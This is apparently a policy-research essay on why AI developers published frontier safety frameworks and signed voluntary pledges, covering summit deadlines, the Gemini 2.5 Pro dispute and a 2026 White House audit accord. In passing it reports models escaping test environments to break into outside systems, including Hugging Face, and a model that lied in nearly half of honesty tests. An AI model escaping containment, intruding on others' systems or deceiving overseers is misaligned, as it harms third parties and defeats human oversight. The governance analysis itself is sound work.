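| Google DeepMind, second version | 4 February 2025 | Six days before Paris |
| Microsoft and Amazon, first versions | February 2025 | Within days of Paris |
| xAI, draft | February 2025 | Within days of Paris |
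| xAI, final version | August 2025 | Six months after Paris |
| Google DeepMind, third version | September 2025 | None nearby |
| Google DeepMind, version 3.1 | April 2026 | Two months after a summit in India |

When Meta published its framework, the forum post *Meta Frontier AI Framework* predicted several more within a week, as companies tried "to look like they're meeting" the Seoul commitments. It was right, at least about the timing. OpenAI already had a policy, so on 7 February it published a progress report, *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks* (2025). The same day, the British government added more companies to the list of signatories.

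Google DeepMind's case is different from Meta's. It had told the British government in October 2023 that it was preparing a framework, so the Seoul summit probably determined little more than the week of publication. The framework was unfinished when it came out, and the company planned to have it fully working by early 2025. Three days after publishing it, on the eve of the summit, Google DeepMind (2024) called for a common global approach to frontier safety. It had an obvious interest in one because it had just accepted limits that most competitors had not. Its safety researchers later wrote, in a 2024 summary of the company's safety work, that the framework followed "the approach of responsible capability scaling", which is the British government's phrase, and was similar to Anthropic's and OpenAI's policies. They evidently knew both their rivals' policies and the government's guide.

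Meta had shown no sign in 2023 of planning a policy. The Center for AI Policy's *Meta's Frontier AI Framework* pointed out that the release was not entirely at the company's discretion, because Meta had already promised a framework in Seoul. The framework appeared sixteen months after the first request and one week before the deadline, which fits that explanation well.

xAI met the deadline only with a draft. The draft applied to future models that the company was not yet developing, and xAI planned to revise it within three months. May passed without a new version. In July xAI released Grok 4, its most capable model at the time, and it published the final policy in August. That version contained measurable limits, but some were very loose. One let xAI release a model that lied in just under half of the cases in a test of honesty under pressure.

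### What Google DeepMind and Meta promised

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework uses Critical Capability Levels. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review of the latest version, describes these as the levels at which a model may pose a heightened risk of severe harm without added safeguards. The company tests its models for early signs that they are approaching a level, then prepares the corresponding safeguards against theft of the model's weights and misuse by customers.

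The second version, released a week before the deadline, strengthened DeepMind's policy and dealt with models that might deceive people to escape their control. Semafor's *Google releases new AI safety framework* (2025) quotes Tom Lue, the company's general counsel, as saying that a company at the forefront of capabilities had to be at the forefront of safety as well. But in the same version DeepMind warned that its adoption of these measures might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones, an exception that the Seoul text does not contain.

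In September 2025 it added more kinds of risk, including harmful manipulation, five months after OpenAI had stopped tracking persuasion. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that safeguards now had to be in place before a model crossed a dangerous boundary. Version 3.1 (April 2026) added another kind of capability level and a stricter security standard. The review of that version is positive about both, but describes the new governance section as thin and notes that the company still relies on its own judgement with little outside accountability.

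Meta built its Frontier AI Framework around outcomes instead of abilities. It listed six catastrophic outcomes involving cyberattacks or chemical and biological weapons, including a fully automated attack that takes over a well-protected corporate network. If a model would "uniquely enable" someone to bring about one of these outcomes, and Meta could not reduce the risk, Meta would stop developing it. Meta would not release a model that gave significant help towards one.

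Because of the word "uniquely", Meta could find that a model was below the highest threshold if earlier models, possibly its own, had already made the same attack possible. Suppose an attack has ten difficult steps, and attackers can already get help with all ten from models that anyone can download. A new Meta model that guided them through the same steps would not uniquely enable the attack, even if it did so faster. This makes some sense, since withholding a model does little good when an equally good one is freely available. But it also means that the thresholds rise as the industry becomes less careful, much as they do under the escape clauses of Anthropic and OpenAI.

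The Center for AI Policy also objected that Meta considered only people misusing a model, even though experts expected 2025 to be a year of AI agents acting with less supervision. Meta has since revised the framework and renamed it the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*. Version 1.1 described how Meta develops and "releases" frontier AI. The second version uses "deploying" in the same sentence, which is a more natural word for a company that keeps some of its models on its own servers.

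Microsoft and Amazon made similar promises more briefly. Microsoft said it would pause development and release if it found a risk it could not sufficiently reduce. Amazon set "critical capability thresholds" for weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research, and promised not to release a model that crossed one without suitable safeguards.

### The dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro

The most public argument about the Seoul pledge concerned Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google made the model available on 25 March 2025, six weeks after the Paris summit, but published no safety documentation for it until mid-April. The first document had little detail. In a fuller version at the end of April, Google disclosed that the model had reached an early warning level for help with cyberattacks and that it had sped up its work on safeguards as a result.

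In August 2025 about 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing Google of breaking its Seoul commitments. PauseAI, a campaign group that wants a halt to frontier AI development, organised the letter. The signatories thought that publishing a safety report weeks after releasing a model defeats the purpose of reporting, and that other companies might do the same. Google replied that it was honouring its public commitments, including those from Seoul, and that Gemini 2.5 had gone through rigorous safety checks, some by outside testers such as the British government's own institute. It had also described the model's March release as experimental.

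Google has a reasonable defence on the wording of the Seoul pledge, because the companies promised to be open about how they carried out their frameworks but set no deadline for reporting on each model. The parliamentarians have the better argument about the pledge's purpose. "Experimental" is a weak excuse for a model that the public could already use, and people learned of the cyber warning about a month after they could have acted on it. Nobody had the authority to settle the dispute. The letter came from individual members of both houses, not from the government, which had negotiated the pledge and could have complained with more force.

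### Whether a deadline changes what a company does

The Gemini case is also the best evidence that these policies affect conduct. Google's staff tested the model against a level the company had set in advance, found an early warning and moved work on safeguards forward. Without the framework they might well have run similar tests, since DeepMind had told the British government in 2023 that it was already developing them, but they would not have agreed in advance which result required a response. The effect was modest, but it came from inside the company when no summit was approaching.

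Amazon's policy probably changed something too. In 2023 the company replied that nobody had yet defined a capability. By February 2025 its staff had to define several, decide what safeguards each required and get senior managers to approve the result. A safety researcher who wants to delay a model can now cite a public promise instead of a personal opinion. It is not publicly known whether anyone at Amazon, Microsoft or Meta has done so.

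A deadline is much better at getting a policy published than at making it good. Officials could see on the day of the Paris summit whether a company had published a document, but it would have taken them weeks to find out whether its thresholds were sensible or its staff could run the tests. A company in a hurry will naturally work on the part others can see. xAI's draft, the clearest example, let the company claim to have published something in time but placed no limits on the model that xAI released five months later.

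The Seoul text set no deadline after Paris for improving the policies, so what companies did next depended on other reasons. xAI took six months to finish its draft. Google DeepMind revised its framework twice more. The April 2026 version, which tightened its security standard, was the only one it released without a press release. A company that cared only about looking responsible at summits would have had little reason to make that change, and even less to make it unannounced.

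## The White House accord of September 2026

Alarm about AI rose sharply again in September 2026, and on September 29 six companies signed a new set of voluntary commitments at the White House. The accord is a second test of the same explanation, because if the 2023 surge caused the earlier pledges, another surge should produce more of them. But conditions were quite different from those in 2023. Donald Trump was now president, and he had rescinded Biden's executive order on AI and opposed new federal rules.

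### From the June order to the September alarm

Trump signed his own AI order on 2 June 2026. AGORA's *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security* (2026), an entry in a database of AI laws, lists the order's main parts as cyber defence, a clearinghouse for AI security and classified benchmarks for AI models. Biden had required developers to share test results, but Trump's order only encouraged them to give the government and some operators of critical infrastructure access to advanced models 30 days before release. Earlier drafts had set 90 days, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026).

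The framework for this voluntary testing was still not public in September. In ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), a group of organisations urged the administration to publish it because Congress was considering its own rules for frontier AI and needed to see the framework. Officials trying to calm voters would have had good reason to publish it unprompted. The June order therefore looks more like security policy than a response to public alarm, and it came a month before OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face.

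*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that Meta disclosed a testing incident of its own after that breach, and that by the end of September Anthropic had reported four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from test environments and got into other organisations' systems without permission.

In September, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. Coxon warned that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly, and public attention to AI risk surged, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter that month. Some industry leaders added to the alarm, as they had in 2023. Dario Amodei and other chief executives called for slower development after the incidents.

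The size of this rise is harder to measure than that of 2023, because Pew's 2026 poll on concern about AI dates from June, before the incidents and the resignation. The press did treat September as a crisis. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes the preceding months as the most alarming run of AI safety failures so far.

### An accord drafted by Meta's chief executive

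Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, drafted the 2026 accord, whereas White House officials had led the drafting in 2023. *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026) traces the idea to him, and *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026) pieces together the rest from several news reports. A week before the signing, Zuckerberg sat beside Mike Johnson, the speaker of the House of Representatives, at a state dinner for the Chinese president, and their conversation gave him the idea. He then talked with Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, about principles for the executives' next meeting with Trump, and sent round a draft. Huang gathered support, and two of Politico's five sources said that he and administration officials also helped shape the text.

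Trump signed the accord on 29 September with Huang, Zuckerberg, Amodei, Sundar Pichai of Google, Greg Brockman of OpenAI and Elon Musk, whose AI company xAI is now part of SpaceX. Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon came to the lunch, but neither company signed, although both had signed the voluntary pledges of July 2023.

Given this history, a government demand is a poor explanation for the accord's terms. Officials did provide the occasion for the accord, since executives about to meet a president during a crisis will want something to offer him. But nobody has reported that Trump asked for audits or threatened a law if he did not get them.

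Zuckerberg had also distanced Meta from the calls for a slowdown. No source says he wrote the accord to prevent one, but two of his main competitors were talking about training models more slowly, and the accord let the industry agree on audits without agreeing to slow development.

### Four undertakings and five dates

webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) reproduces much of the text. Each company that trains and releases frontier models promises four layers of "controls and audits":

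1. internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and after release, with attention to cyber, biological and chemical threats and to models that hack into systems by themselves;
2. an internal team with enough authority to check that those controls work and that the company fixes any problems;
3. an independent outside auditor or evaluator who assesses the same controls;
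4. an independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of these people and makes sure the company acts on them.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to update their standards and conceded that "over time, it may make sense to codify these steps" in law.

The accord set no timetable. The companies agreed to one on 3 December, when they met the administration's AI task force, chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Each company is to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a roadmap for its technical controls by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum standards for those controls in place by 31 January 2027 (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

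The fifth date is less firm than the others. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, in The Jerusalem Post, quotes the White House wording that a company "will aim to" have its board committee meet by 31 January to review compliance. There is no deadline for the auditors to finish, so a company could hire one on 31 December and hold its board review a month later, before the auditor has any findings.

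Like the deadline for the Paris summit, these dates mostly apply to things a company can produce quickly, such as a team, a contract and a roadmap. They are still an improvement on July 2023, when the companies set no dates.

### How the accord compares with 2023

| | July 2023 commitments | September 2026 accord |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | Eight promises, few with a measurable standard | Four promises about oversight, with no measurable standard; dates added in December |
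| Verification | Outside experts help test models, and companies publish reports | An outside auditor checks the controls and reports to a board committee |
| Models covered | Mostly future models more powerful than GPT-4 and its peers | Frontier models, during training as well as after release |
| Subjects | Weapons, hacking, self-copying, bias, privacy, watermarks and more | Hacking, biological and chemical threats, alignment |
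| Penalties | None | None |

The accord's largest improvement over the 2023 pledges is in verification. The pledges called for outside experts to look for dangers in the models, while the accord requires an auditor to examine the company, with the results going to directors who can overrule its managers. The accord also covers models in training, which matters because several of the summer's incidents involved models that no customer could use.

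But an auditor who checks whether controls are "operating as intended" is judging them against the company's own intentions. If one company designs its monitoring to catch 95 of every 100 attempts by a model to reach the internet, and another designs its monitoring to catch 50, both can pass as long as their systems perform as designed. The minimum standards due in January might prevent this if they are demanding, but the White House described them as "internal" and published no figures.

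None of the four layers requires a company to publish an audit. Anyone scoring the signatories from public evidence, as researchers did for the 2023 commitments, could confirm that an auditor exists without learning what the auditor found. Human Resources Director's *Trump says AI firms will self-police, so employers should too* (2026) also notes that the pact names no auditors.

The accord also does not include a promise to pause. The companies that signed in Seoul in 2024 agreed not to develop a model at all in an extreme case. Under the accord, a board committee that hears of a serious fault must make sure the company fixes it, but training can continue in the meantime. On this point, the accord is weaker than the Seoul agreement, which many of the same companies signed.

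### What they said about public confidence

The evidence that public feeling mattered is more direct here than anything from 2023. The signatories wrote that the four layers together would give confidence in the technology to each company, its customers and the public. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) describes the meeting as aimed at Americans' fears about AI. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that Zuckerberg stressed the need for public confidence that the technology works as intended. Huang said, "Safety is how trust is earned."

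Sam Altman, who did not sign for OpenAI himself, told CNBC the same day that his company had to make confident safety claims "so that people don't have a bunch of anxiety". People at a ceremony tend to talk about trust whatever their reasons for attending, so such remarks deserve only moderate weight. Still, executives in 2026 named public confidence as one purpose of the commitments, while nobody involved in OpenAI's 2023 promise of computing power cited public opinion.

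Politicians also faced congressional elections in five weeks, and voters in both parties were fighting the construction of data centres near their homes. After the Democrats won sweeping victories, the administration called off a technology panel that was to include Zuckerberg and Huang. *White House cancels tech panel including Zuckerberg and Huang* (Rowe, 2026) links the decision to the anti-AI election results. The task force set its dates for the accord a month after the election. This timing is consistent with the election having put more pressure on the administration to show results, although no official has given the election as the reason.

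Voters' complaints about data centres had little to do with rogue models. Trump dealt with those complaints separately, saying the executives had agreed to support local schools or take steps to reduce energy costs. As in July 2023, voters had little visible influence on the terms.

### Promises already under way

Much of the accord's content predates the September alarm. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026), citing CNN, reports that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing an industry body to test advanced models before September's uproar, and that an essay Demis Hassabis published in July had prompted the talks. The body would test models before their release. Hassabis wanted something like the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, through which American brokers regulate themselves. The companies were therefore considering outside testing before Coxon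 resigned. But the Hugging Face breach also happened in July, and the companies may not have wanted such a body without any incidents.

Deutscher (2026) reports in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* that several of the recommended practices were already in place at the six companies. The start-up AIUC had released a standard for AI safety audits in 2025, with advice from several AI companies. Anthropic already used outside reviewers and board approval for some of its risk reports, so signing probably required little of it beyond formalizing existing arrangements. The accord may require more of xAI, whose own scaling policy was six months late, and of Nvidia, which is mainly a chipmaker.

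### What the companies gained

On the morning of the signing, Trump promised to "never stifle the growth" of AI and rejected calls for guardrails. According to Basu's summary of the terms at the lunch, the companies were to press ahead, project optimism and police themselves. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reports that Trump also backed building data centres rapidly despite local objections.

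The companies did not need to offer audits in exchange for freedom from a slowdown. Trump had opposed regulation before Zuckerberg wrote anything, and the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them the same day, according to Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*.

Congress was a more plausible worry. Three days after the signing, Gold (2026) reported in *The AI industry balances Trump and a changing Washington* that industry leaders were bracing for a Democratic Congress despite their warm welcome at the White House. The timing fits the pre-emption theory, as does the fact that the idea began in a conversation with the speaker of the House. The speaker told reporters that an earlier set of congressional proposals was obsolete and that agreement was "elusive".

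The clause about codifying the steps in law fits this explanation less well, because a company that wanted no law at all would have left it out. But if Congress was going to act anyway, a law requiring audits and board committees would burden these companies far less than one limiting training, so the clause may have been an attempt to suggest which law to pass.

Two signatories also had to consider investors and courts. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares, and its prospectus warned of "significant and unpredictable legal claims", according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. OpenAI faced a class action over the Hugging Face breach. An outside audit can help a company show investors and judges that it took care, but a critical one could become evidence against it.

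### Reception

Trump called the accord "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution. David Sacks, who advises him on AI, said the companies were accepting responsibility for safety. Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, defended the accord in more measured terms, saying it balances regulation with the freedom companies need to innovate, including in safety.

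His colleague Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the same university, doubted that anyone should put "so much faith in self-policing" and expected incidents like the summer's to do more harm as models improve. Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, wanted legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers, arguing that the American people bear the consequences of unsafe decisions.

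Jia and Pascal have the stronger case if the accord is supposed to replace a law. A company that skips its audit loses only some reputation, and Trump doubted that outsiders could check much, telling reporters that it is "very hard" to get into such complex models. The accord is easier to defend as a first step. Amodei and Zuckerberg both called it "a start", though they probably wanted it to lead to different things. Amodei told reporters that how to address the risks was still under discussion, and two months later he delayed the training of Anthropic's next model.

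### What a second case adds

In 2023 a sceptic could say that the surge and the pledges had merely coincided. That is harder to maintain after it has happened twice. Suppose that if alarm causes pledges, a surge has a 60% chance of producing a joint pledge within a few months, and that if it doesn't, the chance of one turning up anyway is 15%. Each surge that a pledge follows then makes the causal explanation four times as likely compared with coincidence. Starting from even odds, one case gives 4 to 1, or 80%, and two give 16 to 1, or about 94%. (The percentages are invented, and the sum treats the two cases as independent.)

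The arithmetic doesn't weaken a rival explanation that predicts the same events. If more capable models cause both the alarm and the pledges, a pledge is just as likely to follow each surge of alarm as it would be if public pressure caused the pledges, so the two cases are not evidence for one explanation over the other. Models in 2026 were far more capable than GPT-4, and by then, unlike in 2023, they had broken into other people's computers.

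Biden's officials wanted binding rules, so the 2023 pledges could be credited to their determination. That explanation doesn't fit the 2026 accord, which the companies signed even though Trump's officials wanted no such rules. But the change of president also makes the two cases harder to compare, because a promise to a government that might regulate is different from a promise to one that has said it won't.

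AI companies also continued to make pledges outside Washington. LaCasse reports in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia and Microsoft agreed to ten principles for "responsible development" after King Charles III invited AI developers and others to a meeting in Scotland. Negotiations took about two months and ended by early December. Microsoft's signature suggests that its absence from the White House accord did not reflect a general refusal to make voluntary pledges.

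Real incidents are the most serious confounder, because they gave engineers and directors reason to want better controls even without press coverage. The accord's language about models that hack into systems clearly reflects the summer's failures. The order of events helps a little to separate the effect of the incidents from that of the alarm. OpenAI halted work in July and tightened its security rules in August, before the September alarm. But the companies did not make a joint public promise until nearly three months after the Hugging Face breach, when attention was at its height and they were preparing for a lunch with the president.

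## What differences between companies show about pressure

Every Western AI developer faced rising alarm in the same months of 2023, but the companies responded at very different speeds. Anthropic published a scaling policy that September, Meta waited until February 2025, and Apple has never published one. If the alarm had affected every company equally, it could not explain these gaps. Either the companies differed in something else, such as their founders' beliefs, or the alarm put more pressure on some than on others.

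### Ten companies compared

Two independent ratings help to compare the companies. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) grades nine developers from A to F. Seven outside experts set the grades after reading evidence on 37 indicators, from tests for dangerous abilities to the protection of whistleblowers. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, by Stelling, Murray and colleagues at SaferAI (2025), covers only scaling policies. It scores twelve of them on 65 criteria drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic came first in both ratings.

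Neither rating is neutral. The Future of Life Institute published the 2023 pause letter, and one indicator in its rating is whether a company's people signed a 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence. This favors companies whose leaders share the institute's fears, so a high grade is poor evidence that such fears lead to good policies. The researchers behind the other rating disclose that SaferAI helped the Emirati company G42 write its policy, which came third. They also scored the version of Anthropic's policy that preceded its 2026 rewrite.

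The table's last column gives the institute's overall grade and then SaferAI's score for the policy, if there is one. Neither organisation rated Inflection or Apple, so their scores come from *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*. The other columns describe 2023 unless they give a later date. Companies did not publish comparable counts of safety staff, so those entries are rough.

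| Company | First scaling policy | Leaders' views on catastrophic risk | Safety staff | Public visibility | Closeness to the frontier | Open weights | Latest rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | September 2023 | Chief executive signed the extinction statement | Several research teams | Low | At the frontier | No | C+; 34% |
| OpenAI | December 2023 | Chief executive signed the extinction statement | About 20 on superintelligence alone | Very high | At the frontier | Not its best models | C; 33% |
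| Google DeepMind | May 2024 | Chief executive signed the extinction statement | An alignment team, among others | High, through Google | At the frontier | Smaller models | C; 20% |
| Meta | February 2025 | Mostly dismissive | A responsible AI team | Very high | Somewhat behind | Yes | D+; 21% |
| xAI | Draft in February 2025, final in August 2025 | Founder signed the pause letter | No clear team in 2026 | High, through Elon Musk | New in 2023, close by 2025 | Older models | F; 16% |
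| Inflection | None | Co-founder wrote a book of warnings | Not known | Low | Fairly close, until 2024 | No | 37% (White House pledges) |
| Mistral | None | Leaders play down the risk | Not known | Low | Behind | Yes | F |
| Apple | None | Little said in public | Not known | Very high | Far behind | Small models | 13% (White House pledges) |
| Z.ai, formerly Zhipu | None | Chief executive signed the 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence | More than 10 in 2026 | Low outside China | Close by 2026 | Yes | D- |
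| DeepSeek | None | Little said in public | Not known | Low until 2025 | Close by 2025 | Yes | F |

### Worried founders and powerful models

Anthropic went first and OpenAI second, although OpenAI had far more to lose from public anger. That order fits the explanation that companies made their pledges out of conviction. Anthropic had announced plans for a policy by March 2023, when few people had heard of the company.

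GPT-4 led the field, so capability alone would have put OpenAI first. That Anthropic published first is therefore evidence that conviction mattered. For the rest of the order, conviction is hard to separate from capability. The first three companies to publish were the three in the table whose chief executives had signed the extinction statement, but they were also the three at the frontier, and a company with a stronger model has more reason to plan for dangerous ones, whatever its founders believe.

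Google DeepMind's delay counts against the view that alarm caused the pledges. Hassabis had signed the extinction statement and DeepMind's researchers had led the May 2023 paper on testing for extreme risks, but the company published its safety policy eight months after Anthropic. One likely reason is that DeepMind belongs to Google, so its leaders had to persuade a parent company first, unlike founders who run their own companies. The Future of Life Institute notes that DeepMind's leaders regularly discuss extreme risks in interviews and that Google's do not. At the Paris summit in 2025, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said that "the biggest risk could be missing out".

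A powerful model also doesn't lead to a safety policy by itself. By January 2025, DeepSeek had released a reasoning model that competed with OpenAI's o1 (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). Eighteen months later, it still had no published safety policy.

### Meta and xAI

Meta's timing is evidence that public pressure did not set the order in which companies published scaling policies. If it had, companies with famous products should have moved first. Meta runs some of the most widely used apps in the world and had been through years of scandal over social media, yet it published nearly seventeen months after Anthropic. Its leaders did not share the fear that scaling policies address. Zuckerberg described deception by AI as one of the "longer-term theoretical risks" and said that Meta focused more on the risks it could already see. Apple is a weaker counterexample because it had no frontier model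 for anyone to fear.

A scaling policy would also have restricted Meta more than it restricted Anthropic. When Anthropic thought a model might help someone make a weapon, it could add filters and keep selling the model. Once Meta has released a model's weights, anyone can run the model without filters, and Meta cannot monitor misuse or take the weights back, so a promise to contain dangerous models is close to a promise not to release them. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence found in its 2023 review that Meta lost marks mainly on securing weights and preventing misuse, and linked this to the company's position on open models. Of the four companies in the table that regularly released strong models openly, only Meta has published a policy.

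Meta's policy came late, but Stelling and colleagues ranked it just above Google DeepMind's, partly because Meta described in more detail how a model might lead to a catastrophe, and partly because DeepMind used more phrases that left it free to do nothing. Meta also rose from sixth to fourth in the institute's index by July 2026, after new leaders had taken over its AI work. One of them, Alexandr Wang, had co-written a paper warning that superintelligence could help rogue actors make biological weapons. The improvement is more consistent with the new leaders' convictions than with public pressure, since public concern had hardly changed. But the institute points out that American and European legal deadlines were approaching, which gave Meta a reason to write more regardless of who was in charge.

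xAI is the hardest case for the explanation from conviction. Musk called AI humanity's "biggest existential threat" in 2014 and signed the pause letter in 2023. If a founder's fear were enough, xAI should have been among the first. Its youth is a partial excuse. Musk announced the company in July 2023, and it published a draft nineteen months later, whereas Anthropic took about twenty-eight months from its first funding announcement to its policy. But Anthropic had no model to follow, and by 2025 xAI could have adapted any of several.

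xAI's final policy is harder to excuse than the delay. Stelling and colleagues report that the draft contained specific thresholds for dangerous capabilities and that xAI left them out of the final policy in August 2025. Grok 4, released a month earlier, had already exceeded the draft's threshold for cyberattacks. A founder may fear AI and still think that this kind of document does little good. He may also lack staff who would write one and argue for it, and the institute found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI in 2026. Both explanations are plausible, but each makes the theory of conviction harder to test. If a founder's fear matters only when the company also has influential safety researchers, the theory is about the researchers rather than the founder.

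### Copying a rival or meeting a deadline

Anthropic claims some credit for its rivals' policies. It says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar ones "within a few months" of its own, as it had hoped. That is accurate for OpenAI, which took three months, but Google DeepMind took eight.

The later publication dates follow the summits much more closely than they follow Anthropic's. Of seven large developers that published a policy in the two years from September 2023, five released their first version within a week of the Bletchley, Seoul or Paris summit: Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and, with its draft, xAI. The other two were Anthropic and OpenAI. The weeks on either side of the three summits make up about 6% of those two years.

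If companies were copying their competitors, more of them should also have published policies after the deadline, but new publications seem to have stopped. METR compared three policies in August 2024. METR (2025) listed twelve in March 2025, the month after the Paris summit, and METR listed the same twelve in December 2025. Perhaps every company open to persuasion had published by then, but the timing suggests that the deadline caused the rush.

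Imitation explains the policies' content better than pressure does. Williams and Freund write that many companies modelled their policies on Anthropic's. Their shared outline is weak evidence of imitation, because the Seoul pledge required most of it. But each company could choose which dangers to cover, so those choices are better evidence. Half of the twelve policies cover AI that does AI research, a danger that few newspapers discussed in 2023. The companies probably got the idea of covering it from one another, or from the same small circle of specialists.

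The companies copied one another only in part. Cohere, a Canadian company, explicitly declined to cover models that replicate themselves, arguing that the research on this danger was immature. Stelling and colleagues calculated how well a company would score if it adopted the best wording that any of the twelve had published on each criterion. Suppose one policy scores 60, 20 and 10 on three criteria, and another scores 10, 20 and 60. Each averages 30, but a company that copied the better answer every time would average 47. In the real data, such a company would score 51%, while the median policy scored 18%.

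The gap was widest in governance, at 75% against 20%. Only Anthropic described a role like that of an executive in charge of risk, and seven of the twelve policies did not mention internal audit. Companies could have borrowed these arrangements from banks or airlines as easily as from Anthropic. Most copied the outline of a scaling policy but left out the parts that would let someone inside the company object to a decision. A company would do this if it mainly wanted to avoid looking careless beside its rivals.

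Williams and Freund note that Anthropic in turn promised in its 2026 policy to make a significant effort to match a competitor's safeguards if they work better and cost about the same.

### The companies without a policy

Sixteen companies signed the Seoul pledge in 2024, and four more have joined since. Twelve of these twenty have published scaling policies. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* reports that, of the other eight, IBM summarised its existing rules for AI, Samsung published a policy for AI that runs on its devices, and six had published nothing: Inflection, Mistral, Zhipu, Minimax, 01.AI and the Technology Innovation Institute. Apple, DeepSeek and Alibaba have neither signed the pledge nor published a policy.

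Every company with a policy is therefore a signatory, but this overstates the pledge's effect because companies chose whether to sign. Those already willing to write a policy had the least reason to refuse, so some of the twelve would have published one without the pledge.

Mistral most clearly shows how little a signatory risked by ignoring the deadline, which was a summit hosted by the company's home country, France. The Future of Life Institute graded Mistral last of the nine companies and reported that its leaders play down the risks of frontier AI and at times dismiss them. Mistral might still have a policy that the public cannot read, because it has signed the European Union's code of practice, under which companies may have to give regulators a safety framework.

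Inflection signed the White House commitments in July 2023 and answered the British government that autumn. Its co-founder Mustafa Suleyman published a book the same year about the dangers of AI and biotechnology. In March 2024 Microsoft hired Suleyman and most of the staff, and Inflection stopped competing at the frontier. Digital Watch's *Leading tech companies commit to responsible development of AI* lists Inflection among the companies that signed in Seoul two months later, but it never wrote the policy. The person most likely to insist on one had left, and the company no longer had much use for it.

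Chinese developers are the closest comparison group, because they were much less exposed to Western newspapers, senators and campaigners. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* reported in 2025 that no Chinese company had kept its Seoul pledge. This is what we would expect if Western pressure mattered, but Chinese companies differ in other ways too. They already answer to binding rules, and Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026) says they generally treat safety as a matter of compliance. Chinese regulators are mainly concerned with political content and information security, so compliance does not lead to a scaling policy. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025) also records that 17 Chinese companies endorsed a separate, local set of safety commitments.

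Z.ai shows that a company without a published policy may still be cautious. Its chief executive signed the 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence, which no leader at Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind did. The company told the institute that it had an internal plan for controlling advanced AI but had not published it because the field was changing so quickly. In August 2026 it announced a model. Semafor's *New Chinese model adds to AI competition* (2026) reports that the model beat one of Anthropic's strongest on a cybersecurity test. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai held back the weights for two weeks to test the model and strengthen its safeguards. The delay was short, but Z.ai chose it when its own model became dangerous, and no published threshold required it.

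### What membership of the Frontier Model Forum marks

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI launched the Frontier Model Forum just after the White House ceremony, and Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. These six companies also received the highest scores in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, averaging 74%, compared with 41% for the other ten.

A little of that gap comes from the scoring. Seven companies received a point for sharing information about risks, largely because they belonged to the Forum. One point out of 30 is about 3 percentage points, so most of the 34-point gap remains.

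Forum membership probably reflects a company's size and resources more than anything the Forum did. A large company has security engineers, lawyers and writers who can produce the published evidence that the study counted. A start-up with the same intentions might publish nothing. But wealth alone is not enough, since Apple came last and Nvidia scored 50%. Apple had signed late, and neither company mainly sold frontier models. The six members had the money, and reporters and officials were also asking them how they tested their models.

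The higher scores of companies that signed the White House commitments early are almost the same result as the higher scores of Forum members, because the seven companies that signed in July 2023 were the Forum's six members and Inflection. Inflection signed on the same day as the others but scored 37%, below the average for companies that signed in September. This is weak evidence, since Inflection is only one company and had lost most of its staff, but nothing here suggests that signing early made a company more careful.

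Joining the Forum did not make any company adopt a scaling policy sooner either. All six members have one, but Microsoft adopted its policy nineteen months after helping to found the Forum. Once a company had decided to write a policy, the Forum may have made it easier to copy others, since it publishes technical reports on implementing such policies. Its members have also agreed to share information about threats, security flaws and dangerous capabilities. The Forum said in February 2026 that they had shared such information, but did not name the companies or the kinds of information involved.

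### Few cases and a shared cause

The table has ten rows but far fewer than ten independent cases. Five developers that published around the same two summits were partly responding to the same officials. Researchers moved between OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind, wrote papers together and read one another's policies. Worried leaders, an alignment team and a frontier model in 2023 also all occur at the same three companies, so the table cannot separate their effects.

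Differences between companies also cannot rule out a cause that they all shared. Suppose a company publishes a policy once its reasons add up to 100 points, and public alarm gives every company 60. The founders' own worry adds 50 points at one company and 10 at another, so the first reaches 110 and publishes, while the second stops at 70 and does not. The founders' worry explains the whole difference between the two companies, but without the public alarm the first would have had only 50 points and would not have published either.

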